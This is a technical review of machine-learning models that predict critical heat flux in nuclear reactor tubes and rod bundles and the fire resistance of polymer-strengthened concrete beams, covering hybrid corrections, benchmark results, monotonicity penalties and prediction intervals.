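The Biasi (1967) and Bowring (1972) formulas are standard options in reactor codes. According to Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, the Biasi formula fits its 4,500 data points with a root-mean-square error of 7.26%, and the Bowring formula fits its 3,800 with an error of 7%. Both formulas use the tube's diameter D, the pressure P, the mass flux G (the mass of water passing through each square metre per second) and the quality x. Quality is roughly the share of the flow that is steam, and it is negative when the water is too cold to boil.

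The 2006 look-up table, which Groeneveld and colleagues built from nearly 25,000 measurements, lists the critical heat flux of an 8 mm tube for combinations of pressure, mass flux and quality. Engineers multiply the listed value by correction factors for other diameters, uneven heating or rod bundles.

These formulas are summaries of experiments, not laws of physics, and they can give absurd answers outside the conditions of those experiments. In some of the 2025 tests, the Biasi formula returned a negative critical heat flux, which the reactor code reset to zero.

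An exact law does connect the quantities, though. In an evenly heated tube of length L, the water takes up all the heat, so at the outlet

x = (4qL/(GD) − Δh)/h_v

Here Δh is the heat that a kilogram of incoming water needs to reach boiling point, and h_v is the heat that turns a kilogram of boiling water into steam.

Engineers can insert the local quality directly into a formula, or they can fix the inlet conditions and solve the formula and this balance together. The second method produces a smaller error. Suppose the formula's output is too high by *ε*. A higher heat flux means more steam at the outlet, which lowers the formula's output. If the output falls by *a* per unit of quality, and quality rises by *b* per unit of heat flux, the combined solution is too high by only *ε*/(1 + *ab*). The same formula can therefore look accurate in a study that uses the second method and inaccurate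 in one that uses the first.

In *Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy*, Alsafadi, Akins and Wu (2025) used the balance to check artificial data. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce critical heat flux values. They then calculated the quality from each value and compared the result with the recorded quality. This is a fairly weak check of physical consistency, because a quality calculated from the balance satisfies the balance whatever heat flux the network produced. The comparison mostly gives the error in heat flux in different units.

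### Adding a learned correction

Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out the hybrid method in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*. For each experiment, they put the inputs z into the formula F and subtract its prediction from the measured value y. This leaves the formula's remaining error:

r = y − F(z)

They then train a network g to predict r from the same inputs. A new case has no measurement, so the hybrid's prediction is the sum

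F(z) + g(z)

The network's task is easier than predicting the whole critical heat flux, because the formula already accounts for most of the variation.

But nothing in the sum limits the size of g. If the formula gives 400 kW/m² and the network adds −500, the hybrid predicts an impossible −100. Small corrections can also reverse a trend, because the hybrid's slope is the sum of the formula's slope and the correction's. Suppose the formula rises by 10 kW/m² between two nearby flow rates, while the correction goes from +20 to −20. The hybrid then falls by 30, although the correction never exceeds 20 kW/m² in size. So the method by itself doesn't guarantee physically possible values or correct trends, even if the formula has every trend right.

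A developer could limit the correction, for instance by predicting F(z)·(1 + c·tanh g(z)), which always stays within a fraction c of the formula. For c below 1, the result is positive wherever the formula is. However, the network can then no longer correct larger errors, and a trend could still reverse within the permitted range. Furlong and colleagues add their correction without such a limit.

### Training on nine points

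Hybrids have their greatest advantage when data are scarce. In a 2024 experiment that Furlong and colleagues describe in the deployment paper, a network trained on nine measurements had an average error of 48.25%. Two hybrids trained on the same measurements, one built on Biasi and one on Bowring, stayed below 6.40%.

Nearly all of that gap comes from the formulas, which were almost as accurate without any correction. Furlong and colleagues later repeated the test with three kinds of learned model, using only dryout data within the range where both formulas are valid. On these data, the Biasi formula alone was off by 6.94% on average and the Bowring formula by 6.78%. Correcting them with an ensemble of 20 ordinary networks reduced the errors to 6.08% for Biasi and 6.35% for Bowring. Without a formula, the ensemble's error was 35.42%.

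The other two kinds of model were a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions, and a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model. With these, three of the four hybrids were less accurate than the formulas they were meant to correct. The errors were 9.57% and 11.06% for the two Biasi hybrids and 10.32% for one of the Bowring hybrids. The team acknowledges that a hybrid is not guaranteed to be as accurate as its base formula.

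The hybrids' uncertainty estimates, which were based on how closely their networks agreed, were also misleading. In the nine-point test, the 20 networks of the Biasi ensemble differed from one another by only 1.9% on average, but their predictions were off by 6.1%. They probably agreed so closely because they all shared the same formula.

With 7,350 training points, the choice hardly mattered. The ensemble's error was 1.95% without a formula, 1.85% with Biasi and 1.88% with Bowring.

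### The hybrids in a reactor code

In 2025, Furlong and colleagues built three learned models into CTF, a program for analysing reactor cores. CTF treats the water between the rods as parallel channels that exchange mass, momentum and energy. It calculates the conditions at each point, and a separate model then supplies the critical heat flux. The networks add almost nothing to the running time because 1,000 predictions take less than 8 milliseconds.

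The Biasi formula had an average error of 20.55% on 2,458 tube experiments held back from training, and its hybrid had 5.50%. The Bowring formula had 8.98% and its hybrid 2.90%, slightly better than the 3.31% of a network with no formula. These averages exclude the few simulations that failed to finish and the 12 largest errors of each method.

Those 12 errors matter most for safety. The Bowring hybrid had the lowest average error of the five methods, but in the worst case it was less safe than the formula it corrected. Its largest error was 606.57%, compared with 109.40% for the plain formula and 67.51% for the network alone. Unless the hybrid predicted a negative value, an error that large means it predicted about seven times the measured boiling limit, which is unsafe. The error occurred at a low critical heat flux, where a moderate absolute error becomes a large relative one.

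The team also tested the models on 224 British dryout experiments from 1967 that were not in the training database. This time the Biasi hybrid had the lowest average error, at 3.64%. The error was 6.11% for the Bowring hybrid, 7.76% for the network alone, and about 9.5% for each of the two formulas, not counting 18 cases with predictions of zero. All 224 experiments lay between conditions in the training data, so they did not test extrapolation.

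### The international benchmark and its slice tests

The Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has organised a wider comparison. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 models from 31 institutions. Participants trained the models on the 24,579 public measurements in tubes that were used to build the 2006 table, then used them to predict 560 measurements that the organisers had kept secret. About 250 of these were outside the training range, mostly because the tubes were wider than 16 mm.

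On the secret points within the training range, the best models reduced the table's error measures by a factor of two to three. For the wider tubes, the best reduction was about a factor of two. Errors grew sharply outside the range, and neural networks degraded more in wide tubes than tree-based models, which split the inputs into many small regions and assign a value to each. A tree-based model's predictions usually level off beyond its data. This limits how wrong they can be, but it also means the model predicts no effect from further changes in diameter.

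The organisers added ten slice tests to expose unphysical trends that an average error would hide. Each slice fixes four inputs and varies the fifth over 15 equally spaced values. One slice varies the quality from −0.5 to 1 in an 8.14 mm tube at fixed length, pressure and mass flux. The organisers plotted every model's curve beside the nearby measurements. Sudden wiggles would suggest that a model had fitted noise, and a flat line would show that its predictions did not depend on the varied input.

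Most models showed no obvious overfitting. Where there were data, the models mostly agreed on the effects of mass flux, quality and length, but they agreed less on the effect of diameter. Some models' predictions stayed oddly constant as length, pressure or mass flux changed. Where data were missing, the predictions differed widely, even at some points within the overall range of the database, so at least some of the models must have been badly wrong there.

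A slice test has no clear pass threshold, because critical heat flux can rise or fall as pressure or mass flux increases, depending on the other conditions. The organisers therefore could not count violations of a single correct direction, as engineers can with monotonicity penalties for concrete beams. The slices are also coarse, with mass flux values 571 kg/m² per second apart, and like any grid check they can miss behaviour between the points.

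### An input that predicts without causing

Heated length is a harder problem, because a model can respond to it smoothly, match the data and still be relying on a coincidence of the experiments. Rearranging the heat balance shows how:

q = GD(x·h_v + Δh)/(4L)

An 8 mm tube at 7 MPa might have a mass flux of 2,000 kg/m² per second, an outlet quality of 0.3 and a Δh between 100 and 400 kJ/kg. If the tube is 2 m long, the heat flux must be between about 1,100 and 1,700 kW/m². If it is 4 m long, the range is about 550 to 850 kW/m². Knowing the tube's length therefore narrows the range of possible heat fluxes, even without any information about when boiling fails.

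Le Corre and colleagues write that length has a "clear correlation (but no causation!)" with critical heat flux in the database, but nearly all the participants used it anyway. A slice test cannot detect this problem, because the trend exists in the tube data. The problem would appear in a reactor, where water mixes between channels and the simple balance for a single tube no longer holds.

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) left inlet conditions out of the model's inputs because a model given both these and the outlet quality could use the heat balance as a shortcut to the critical heat flux.

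### From tubes to rod bundles

In a fuel bundle, water moves between neighbouring channels, spacer grids disturb the flow, and some rods produce more heat than others. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) tested tube-trained models on a single reference bundle. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) followed with a much larger test in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, running CTF on 4,935 experiments with square bundles of 9, 16 or 25 rods. The program failed to converge on 72, mostly at low flow, which left 4,863.

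The team compared six learned models with the Bowring formula, the 2006 table and W-3, a formula for rod bundles. None of the learned models was trained on bundle data. The local models use only the diameter, pressure, mass flux and quality at the point in question, and the semilocal models also use the heated length.

| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle predictions more than 25% off |
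|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 formula | not tested | 24.50% | 48.96% |
| Bowring formula | 32.51% | 36.89% | 64.57% |
| 2006 table | 11.86% | 23.47% | 45.71% |
| Local network alone | 7.61% | 20.24% | 38.70% |
| Local hybrid on Bowring | 7.71% | 28.67% | 56.71% |
| Local hybrid on the table | 6.92% | 15.46% | 29.10% |
| Semilocal network alone | 5.43% | 18.33% | 31.96% |
| Semilocal hybrid on Bowring | 5.54% | 20.55% | 41.29% |
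| Semilocal hybrid on the table | 5.05% | 21.76% | 43.24% |

The Bowring formula looks much less accurate on tubes here than in the 2025 deployment, largely because CTF put the local quality directly into the formula this time instead of solving the heat balance.

The tube figures for the hybrids built on the table also call for some caution. In 2025, Furlong and colleagues refused to use the table as a base because its makers had built it from the same measurements the team used for testing. A hybrid could therefore gain information about the test cases through the table. The 15.46% result does not have this problem because the bundle experiments come from a separate database, compiled for the Electric Power Research Institute.

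#### Why a poor formula hurts

On tubes, the local network and the local Bowring hybrid were almost equally accurate, with errors of 7.61% and 7.71%. In bundles, their errors rose to 20.24% and 28.67%, a gap that an engineer could not have predicted from the tube results. The hybrid was still more accurate than the Bowring formula alone, but less accurate than the uncorrected table and the local network, which uses no formula.

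The likely reason is that the bundle conditions overlap little with the training data. About 67% of them fell within the tubes' range for every input taken separately. But Furlong and colleagues found that only 48.7% fell within the convex hull of the training data, the region between actual training points, when the four local inputs were considered together, and 35.6% when heated length was added. In standardised units, the typical bundle condition was 0.692 from the nearest training point, while the training points were typically 0.024 apart.

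Where tube data are dense, a network can correct the errors of almost any formula, so the choice of formula makes little difference. Outside that range, the network has no data from which to learn the correction, so the formula's errors remain in the prediction. Whether the formula helps or hurts then depends on how accurate it is there. The hybrids did well in the nine-point test because the team had restricted the data to conditions where both formulas were accurate.

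#### Why heated length helped one model and hurt another

Adding heated length improved every learned model on tubes, but in bundles it raised the median error of the hybrid built on the table from 15.46% to 21.76%. That hybrid, the most accurate method on tubes, fell to fifth place in bundles, behind the semilocal network with no formula.

The shortcut through the heat balance does not easily explain this reversal, because including length helped the other two models in bundles. It lowered the error of the network alone from 20.24% to 18.33%, and that of the Bowring hybrid from 28.67% to 20.55%. If reliance on length were the main problem, semilocal models should also do badly when the heating varies along the rods, but they generally did about as well as with even heating, or better. The team concludes that the value of a correction depends on both the base formula and the choice of inputs,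 but the results do not show why this particular combination failed. The ranking also changed with bundle size. For the 25-rod bundles, the semilocal network alone had the lowest error, at 15.35%.

#### A diameter that means something else

Most of the mismatch with the training data comes from one input, diameter. A bundle has no tube diameter, so CTF uses the heated equivalent diameter, which is four times the flow area A divided by the heated perimeter p:

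D = 4A/p

For a heated tube, the equivalent diameter equals the actual diameter. In a typical pressurised water reactor, where the rods are 9.5 mm thick and spaced 12.6 mm apart, the channel between four rods has an equivalent diameter of 11.8 mm. If an unheated tube of the same size replaces one of the rods, the heated perimeter falls by a quarter and the equivalent diameter rises to 15.7 mm, although the water still flows through the same space.

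A network trained on tubes has learned the effect of a wider channel, and it applies that effect to a change in heating. About a third of the bundle conditions also had an equivalent diameter larger than any in the training data. Checking that each input is within its permitted range would find those cases, but it would miss the rest, where the equivalent diameter is within range but has a different meaning than it does for tubes.

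#### What the bundle errors mean for safety

All nine methods tended to predict too low a limit, which is the safe direction. The local hybrid built on the table underpredicted the least, which makes it more accurate. But underprediction also acts as a hidden safety margin, so designers who switch to the hybrid would have to replace the lost margin with an explicit one.

They would need a large one, because the best hybrid was more than 25% off in 29.10% of cases, compared with the roughly 1.2% that would be expected in the earlier example with a scatter of 10%. Some of the error comes from CTF rather than the boiling model. In one bundle, changing only the assumed rate of turbulent mixing between channels changed the ratio R at the critical point by more than 45%, an uncertainty that no correction to the critical heat flux formula can remove.

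The comparison also omits the strongest competitors, which are formulas made for a single fuel design. According to Le Corre and colleagues, reactor design still requires empirical models developed from measurements on the specific design, over a limited range of conditions. The hybrid has beaten general-purpose methods, which is useful for a new bundle with few measurements, but it has not been shown to beat a design-specific formula.

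### Prediction intervals and the regulator

A designer who has to meet the 95/95 criterion needs to know how far off a prediction might be. Cazzola and colleagues trained networks on 22,872 tube measurements and compared several ways of calculating intervals around the predictions, aiming for 95% of the measured values to fall inside. Their network also ends in a function that returns only positive numbers, a hard constraint that rules out negative predictions like those of the Biasi formula.

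The simplest method was conformal prediction. The team set aside 300 measurements, found the margin that contained 95% of the prediction errors on them, and applied that margin to every prediction. The resulting interval of ±302 kW/m² covered 93.1% of the test cases, slightly below the 95% target. A fixed interval is too wide for some conditions and too narrow for others. Using a second network to predict the likely size of each error raised coverage to 96.9% and reduced the average interval from ±31.4% to ±22.8%. A Bayesian network that learned predictions and uncertainties together covered 95.6% of the test cases with an average interval of ±17.5%.

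The intervals were widest, with some exceeding ±100%, at qualities between 0.25 and 0.5, where boiling failure changes from one type to the other. The networks had no built-in information about this transition, so the wide intervals are good evidence that the uncertainty estimates reflect something physical. They also show designers where an average error is least informative. In the Bayesian network, most of the uncertainty came from scatter in the data (8.6%) rather than from the model (2.2%), so a better network trained on the same inputs would probably not reduce it much.

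To meet the 95/95 criterion, designers need 95% confidence that their allowance for overprediction is large enough in at least 95% of cases. Covering 95% of the test cases does not by itself provide that confidence. One way to get it is to run 59 independent tests and allow for the largest overprediction among them. The chance that none of the 59 falls in the worst 5% of errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. But this calculation and conformal prediction both assume that future cases resemble the tests, so an interval calibrated on tubes is not guaranteed to hold for a rod bundle.

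The 95/95 criterion also applies to neural networks. In 2019, NRC staff published a framework for reviewing critical heat flux models. Reviewers check whether the experimental data are appropriate, whether the developers built the model logically, and whether they have validated it well enough to quantify its error. The first and last of these requirements would be the hardest to meet for a learned model trained on tube data. The NRC supplied the benchmark's database and entered a neural network of its own, and the organisers presented their results at an NRC workshop in September 2025. But none of the studies described here reports that the NRC has approved a learned model for calculating a reactor's margin.

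The benchmark's next phase should provide some of the missing evidence. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* plans to have participants estimate uncertainties and transfer their models to unevenly heated tubes and to ring-shaped channels, for which it has 2,215 measurements. Submissions for this phase are due in September 2027, and an exercise on rod bundles will follow. In their 2025 outline of the bundle exercise, Le Corre and colleagues listed an assessment for reactor safety analysis last, with a question mark.

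## Penalising wrong-way responses in the fire resistance of concrete beams

Engineers can say which way a concrete beam's fire resistance should respond to certain changes, whereas the slice tests in the boiling benchmark had no single correct direction to check. Thicker insulation should never make the beam fail sooner, and a heavier load should never make it last longer. Poudel and Kandel (2026), in *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, trained a neural network with penalties for breaking six rules of this kind. The penalties removed most of the wrong-way responses, but the worst overestimate of fire resistance among ordinary beams stayed above four hours.

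### The beam and the design question

Engineers can strengthen an old concrete beam by gluing sheets of fibre-reinforced polymer (strong fibres set in resin) to its surface. The glue is the weak point in a fire because it softens at its glass transition temperature, typically 60 to 120 °C, and even a minor room fire gets hotter than that. The beam then loses most of the added strength, so engineers cover the sheets with insulation.

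Fire resistance is how long a beam lasts in a standard fire before it fails in bending. A designer who needs 120 minutes wants to know whether a proposed beam lasts that long and, if not, how much more insulation it needs. Furnace tests measure fire resistance directly but are expensive, and detailed simulations are too slow for comparing many designs.

The training data come from 21,386 simulated fires in a database that Bhatt, Kodur and Naser published in 2024 (*Dataset on fire resistance analysis of FRP-strengthened concrete beams*). Seventeen numerical inputs describe each beam's dimensions, insulation, materials and load, including the load ratio, which is the bending moment on the beam as a percentage of what it can carry when cold. The fire resistances range from 5 to 300 minutes and average 102. To test extrapolation, Poudel and Kandel set aside the 1,058 beams with load ratios above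 71.2%. They had planned to set aside the beams with the thickest insulation too, but their rule selected none, so this test covers only high loads. They kept 3,050 of the remaining beams for an ordinary test.

### Turning six laws into a penalty

The predicted fire resistance must not fall as the insulation gets thicker or reaches further up the beam's sides, or as the glue's glass transition temperature rises. It must not rise with the insulation's thermal conductivity, the load in kilonewtons or the load ratio.

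A program can calculate the slope ∂F/∂xⱼ of a network's prediction with respect to any input xⱼ. The penalty adds up the slopes that have the wrong sign:

P = Σ₊ mean[max(0, −∂F/∂xⱼ)] + Σ₋ mean[max(0, ∂F/∂xⱼ)]

Here Σ₊ runs over the three inputs that must not lower F, Σ₋ runs over the three that must not raise it, and each mean is taken over a batch of training beams. If the slopes for insulation thickness at three beams are +2, +1 and −0.6, only the last adds to the penalty, and the mean is 0.2. During training, the penalty pushes that slope up towards zero but no further, because a slope with the right sign adds no penalty even if it is far too small.

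Training a network on the slopes of its predictions requires calculating how those slopes change. The common ReLU activation, max(0, z), consists of two straight lines with no curvature, so Poudel and Kandel chose a smooth activation. They also increased the weight of the penalties gradually over the first 30 passes through the data, because with full penalties from the start, the network tended to predict nearly the same time for every beam. A constant prediction breaks none of the six laws but is useless for design.

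A penalty can also compare predictions directly. *Machine Learning Prediction and Interpretability Analysis of the Unconfined Compressive Strength* (2026), a study of chemically stabilised soil, penalises a network if predicted strength rises by more than 0.02 MPa between wetting and drying cycles, for example between cycles 5 and 10. The penalty exempts the first cycle because real samples can gain strength early on. According to the paper, the penalty does not guarantee monotonicity everywhere. The slope penalty does not guarantee it either, because it acts only at the training beams.

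### Artificial beams at full load

One further penalty applies when the network predicts a negative fire resistance. Another applies when its second output, the strength left at failure, exceeds the strength of the cold beam.

One more law lies entirely outside the data. A beam that already carries all it can bear when cold fails almost as soon as a fire weakens it, but no simulated beam has a load ratio above 73.5%. During training, a program therefore copies each batch of beams, replaces their load ratios with random values between 100% and 150%, and penalises predictions above 5 minutes or below zero:

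P₁₀₀ = mean[max(0, F − 5) + max(0, −F)]/σ

The constant σ is the standard deviation of fire resistance in the training data. Without the lower limit, the network could predict large negative times, because the monotonicity penalty does not restrict how steeply F falls as load increases.

The copied beams have a changed load ratio but keep their original load in kilonewtons, so the two inputs contradict each other. On a real beam of fixed span and section, a higher load ratio normally comes with a higher load. The law for load should keep predictions low when both rise, but the response curve that Poudel and Kandel plot as a check also changes only the load ratio, so it does not test that case.

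### Making overestimates cost four times as much

An overestimate of fire resistance is an unsafe error, while an underestimate wastes insulation. The ordinary squared error treats the two alike. Poudel and Kandel replaced it with

L = mean[w(F − y)²]

where y is the simulated fire resistance and w is 0.8 if F is too high and 0.2 if it is too low.

Suppose that beams with identical inputs fail after either 90 or 110 minutes, equally often. The ordinary squared error is lowest at F = 100. The asymmetric loss is lowest at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 110 = 94 minutes, a safety allowance of 6 minutes. If the beams instead fail after 70 or 130 minutes, the best prediction under the asymmetric loss is 82 minutes, an allowance of 18. Unlike a fixed deduction, the allowance increases when the outcome is less certain.

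The weighting also largely determines how often the network overestimates fire resistance, which is the unsafe direction. If the errors are normally distributed, a four-to-one weighting leads to overestimates in about 29% of predictions. The trained network overestimated in 30.2%.

### Separating the loss from the laws

To separate the effects of the physics penalties and the asymmetric loss, Poudel and Kandel trained the same network with both, with each alone, and with neither. They trained each version five times from different random starts. They also trained XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

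| Model | R², ordinary test | Violation rate, ordinary test | Share overestimated, ordinary test | Worst overestimate, ordinary test | Worst overestimate, high loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.870 | 67.7% | 49.1% | 262.6 min | 143.8 min |
| Physics penalties only | 0.877 | 16.4% | 48.5% | 268.4 min | 154.4 min |
| Asymmetric loss only | 0.793 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 269.0 min | 87.8 min |
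| Both | 0.797 | 6.6% | 30.2% | 262.5 min | 80.8 min |
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 0.912 | 55.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The penalties cut the violation rate but barely changed how often the network overestimated fire resistance. The asymmetric loss mainly reduced overestimation. It also lowered the violation rate, even though it encodes no physical law. Poudel and Kandel suggest that this happens because pushing predictions down flattens some of the wrong-way slopes.

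They conclude that the physics penalties do not reduce accuracy. That is a fair reading of 0.877 against 0.870, though the penalised network beat its unpenalised counterpart in only two of the five runs. But the network used for comparison is rather weak. XGBoost had a root-mean-square error of 22.2 minutes on the ordinary test, against 26.3 for the network with physics penalties only and 33.8 for the one with both ingredients.

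Part of the last figure reflects a deliberate allowance, since the full network predicts about 12 minutes too low on average. A designer could get the same allowance by subtracting 12 minutes from every prediction of the plain network. Its root-mean-square error would then be about 29.5 minutes, and if the errors were normally distributed, about a third of its predictions would still be too high. The learned allowance therefore has no clear advantage over subtraction on ordinary beams, but it does at high loads, where subtracting 12 minutes would reduce the plain network's worst overestimate only from 144 minutes to 132, compared with 81 for the full network.

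Penalising overestimates more heavily makes the predictions more cautious but less accurate. When overestimates were penalised 19 times as heavily as underestimates, only 13.8% of the ordinary predictions were too high, but R² fell to 0.529, and at high loads the network did worse than a constant prediction. A weighting of 2.3 to 1 gave a lower average risk-weighted loss at high loads than 4 to 1, but Poudel and Kandel kept 4 to 1, which they had fixed in advance, because its worst errors were smaller.

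They also report more repeatable results. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the risk-weighted loss at high loads fell from 107 to 15 min², which they call "constraint-induced reliability". The name is misleading, because the asymmetric loss alone reduced it to 9, and they acknowledge that the loss accounts for most of the effect. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Predicting Hydration Degree in Cementitious Systems* (2026), a study of how blended cements harden, found no gain in repeatability from a physics penalty across eight random starts. Its penalised network did, however, have no monotonicity violations, with about the same R² as an unpenalised one (0.986 against 0.985).

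### How the violation rate depends on its settings

To measure the violation rate, Poudel and Kandel raise one input of a test beam by a quarter of its standard deviation (about 2.6 mm for insulation thickness) and hold the others fixed. They count a violation if the prediction moves the wrong way by more than half a minute. The table gives the share of beams with a violation in at least one of the six inputs, so its rates are much higher than those for single inputs. The plain network's highest single-input rate was 28.8%, for the glass transition temperature.

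The tolerance allows small errors that add up. If the predicted fire resistance drops by 0.4 minutes for each extra 2.6 mm of insulation, each step passes the check, but 26 mm of extra insulation lowers the prediction by 4 minutes.

The choice of step size can change which model fails more often, although Poudel and Kandel argue that comparisons between models do not depend on the step or the tolerance because every model faces the same test. They concede only that the absolute rate does. Suppose a smooth network predicts 0.3 minutes less fire resistance for each extra millimetre of insulation, while a tree model's prediction stays flat except for a sudden drop of 3 minutes every 26 mm. With a 2.6 mm step, the network's prediction drops by 0.78 minutes and fails for every beam, while the tree model fails for 10%. With a 1.3 mm step, the network's prediction drops by 0.39 minutes and always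 passes, while the tree model still fails for 5%. The measured gap between 6.6% and 55.3% is probably too wide for a change of settings to reverse, but models with closer rates need to be compared at several step sizes.

Violation rates also differed widely between the laws, which the combined rate does not show. Unconstrained XGBoost broke the law on insulation thickness, the input a designer is most likely to change, for only 0.1% of beams, compared with 1.2% for the fully penalised network. XGBoost's violations came mostly from the glass transition temperature (24.9%), the load ratio (15.3%) and the conductivity (15.1%).

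Some of these violations may come from how the database describes its beams. It lists conductivities as low as zero, which is impossible for a real material. The zeros probably mark beams with no insulation. If so, an unprotected beam has the same conductivity value as one with a perfect insulator, and a model that fits those records correctly will predict that fire resistance rises as conductivity increases from zero. That prediction would count as a violation. The database also contains 793 beams with slightly negative insulation thickness, which Poudel and Kandel disclose and keep.

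### Correct slopes and a four-hour error

On the ordinary test, the worst overestimate averaged 262.6 minutes for the plain network and 262.5 for the one with both ingredients. No simulated beam lasted longer than 300 minutes, so a beam that failed in well under an hour probably received a rating of nearly five hours.

The penalties act on slopes, so a prediction can be 260 minutes too high and still respond correctly to every input. The pressure-vessel surrogate that always predicted 30% too much had the same fault on a smaller scale. The asymmetric loss acts on the size of errors, but it made no difference to the worst error either. The worst error was nearly the same in all four networks, so the same few beams may be responsible. The records for those beams could contain mistakes, or the 17 inputs could leave out whatever made them fail early. Poudel and Kandel do not identify the beams.

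The six laws could help find faulty records. If a beam has thicker insulation and a lower load than an otherwise identical beam but fails much sooner, either a record is wrong or one of the laws does not hold for that pair.

At high loads, the worst overestimate fell from 143.8 to 80.8 minutes, but the asymmetric loss produced most of this reduction even without the physics penalties. With the penalties alone, the worst overestimate was 154.4 minutes, which is within the scatter of the plain network's runs, even though the high-load violation rate fell from 56.5% to 8.6%. A model can therefore become much more consistent with physical laws without clearly reducing its most dangerous error.

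### Fifty real furnace tests

Poudel and Kandel also tested the models on 50 real beams from furnace tests, which they had kept out of every stage of training. None of these beams lay fully inside the training range. The simulated steel had yield strengths between 414 and 460 MPa, while the real steel ranged from 364 to 591 MPa and fell outside the simulated range in 43 of the 50 tests. The strength of the real concrete also varied more widely, from 23 to 52 MPa, compared with 27 to 40 MPa in the simulations.

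The networks failed badly when used directly. Poudel and Kandel then applied input clipping, which replaces any input outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. For example, a beam with 591 MPa steel enters the network as one with 460 MPa steel.

| Model | Worst overestimate, unclipped | Worst overestimate, clipped | Beams overestimated, clipped | Root-mean-square error, clipped |
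|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 618.2 min | 210.2 min | 18 of 50 | 70.3 min |
| Physics penalties only | 773.4 min | 145.4 min | 19 of 50 | 61.5 min |
| Asymmetric loss only | 680.2 min | 104.6 min | 15 of 50 | 58.3 min |
| Both | 325.0 min | 31.7 min | 13 of 50 | 56.7 min |
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 60.8 min | 60.8 min | 23 of 50 | 50.2 min |

Without clipping, the network with physics penalties alone had a larger worst error than the plain network. None of the six laws covers steel strength, so the penalties did not constrain how the network responded to the input that was furthest out of range. Adding a seventh law, that stronger steel never shortens a beam's survival, would not have ruled out these overestimates, because it would not limit how fast the prediction rises with steel strength.

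With clipping, the physics penalties seem to help. Adding them to the asymmetric loss reduced the worst overestimate from 104.6 to 31.7 minutes, the best result in the table and the study's main evidence that consistency reduced an unsafe error. But 31.7 minutes is the largest overestimate in only 50 tests, so by the rule of 3/n, worse errors could still affect up to about 6% of similar beams. Poudel and Kandel don't report how much this figure varied between training runs. At high simulated loads, the worst error of the same model design ranged from 69 to 108 minutes, depending on the random start.

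#### What clipping changes

Clipping makes the network assess a different beam from the one the designer entered. Treating strong steel as weaker steel is usually cautious, and Poudel and Kandel expect clipping to err mostly on the safe side. But it can also err on the unsafe side, because it raises a concrete strength of 23 MPa to 27 MPa and lowers an insulation conductivity of 0.67 W/m·K, the highest in the furnace tests, to 0.23 W/m·K, about a third of its actual value.

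The network also learned from the artificial beams that a fully loaded beam fails at once, but clipping prevents it from ever predicting this. If a designer enters a load ratio of 100%, the program changes it to a value from the training range, at most 73.5%, before it reaches the network. A design tool would have to exempt the load ratio from clipping or reject such a beam.

#### Boosted trees on the real beams

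XGBoost made the same predictions with and without clipping, because each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split. It had the lowest root-mean-square error, which Poudel and Kandel dismiss as an artefact. On the 40 beams furthest from the training range, its R² was −0.01, so it did no better than predicting the average fire resistance of those beams.

That criticism applies to the constrained network as well, whose R² on those 40 beams was −0.82, partly because it was designed to predict cautiously. After subtracting each model's average bias, the root-mean-square error over all 50 beams was about 43 minutes for the network and 47 for XGBoost, so the network predicted the differences between beams slightly better. On the study's risk-weighted loss, the two were almost equal, at 692 and 701 min². The network did better on seven moderately unfamiliar beams, with an R² of 0.38 against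 −1.26, but those beams lasted unusually long, which penalises a model whose predictions level off.

Poudel and Kandel conclude that no model they tested can predict the 40 most unfamiliar beams, and that new simulations with a wider range of materials are the first priority. Some of the disagreement with the furnace tests may also come from errors in the simulations, which a surrogate trained on them reproduces.

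### Models that cannot respond the wrong way

A designer who wants a violation rate of zero can use a hard constraint. The basic network construction, described earlier, allows only non-negative weights and activations that never decrease. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* why it took some time to become practical. With ReLU activations, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot describe a benefit that levels off, such as that of thicker insulation. S-shaped activations remove that restriction, but they are harder to train and cap the output, so the network cannot continue a trend beyond its data.

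Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between flattening out on the left and on the right. ReLU also works if every weight is non-positive, because each layer then reverses the direction and an even number of reversals restores it. Structural engineers have used constrained networks for some time. *Predicting the shear strength of rectangular RC beams* (2024) applied them to concrete beams with glued polymer sheets.

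The constraint is even easier to enforce in boosted trees. A tree splits the beams by tests such as whether the insulation is thicker than 20 mm, and assigns each group a value. Under a monotonicity constraint, the program rejects any split that would give the better-insulated group the lower value, and it limits the values of later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. Because every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too. According to Federated XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the software can enforce an increasing or decreasing response to any input.

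Poudel and Kandel compared their network only with unconstrained XGBoost. Constrained trees would have had a violation rate of zero at every step size, and probably high accuracy. Their predictions would still level off beyond the range of the training data, but developers could add artificial beams with full loads and zero fire resistance to the training set. XGBoost also accepts an asymmetric loss. Without this comparison, the study does not show that an engineer needs a penalised network for this problem.

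### The price of exact monotonicity

The most systematic measurements of how much monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy come from lending. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained three kinds of boosted trees on five sets of credit data, with and without the constraints. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The constraints lowered AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and reached 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. The fire database has 21,386 beams and six constrained inputs out of 17, so its models might lose little accuracy, though results from credit data are weak evidence about concrete beams in fire.

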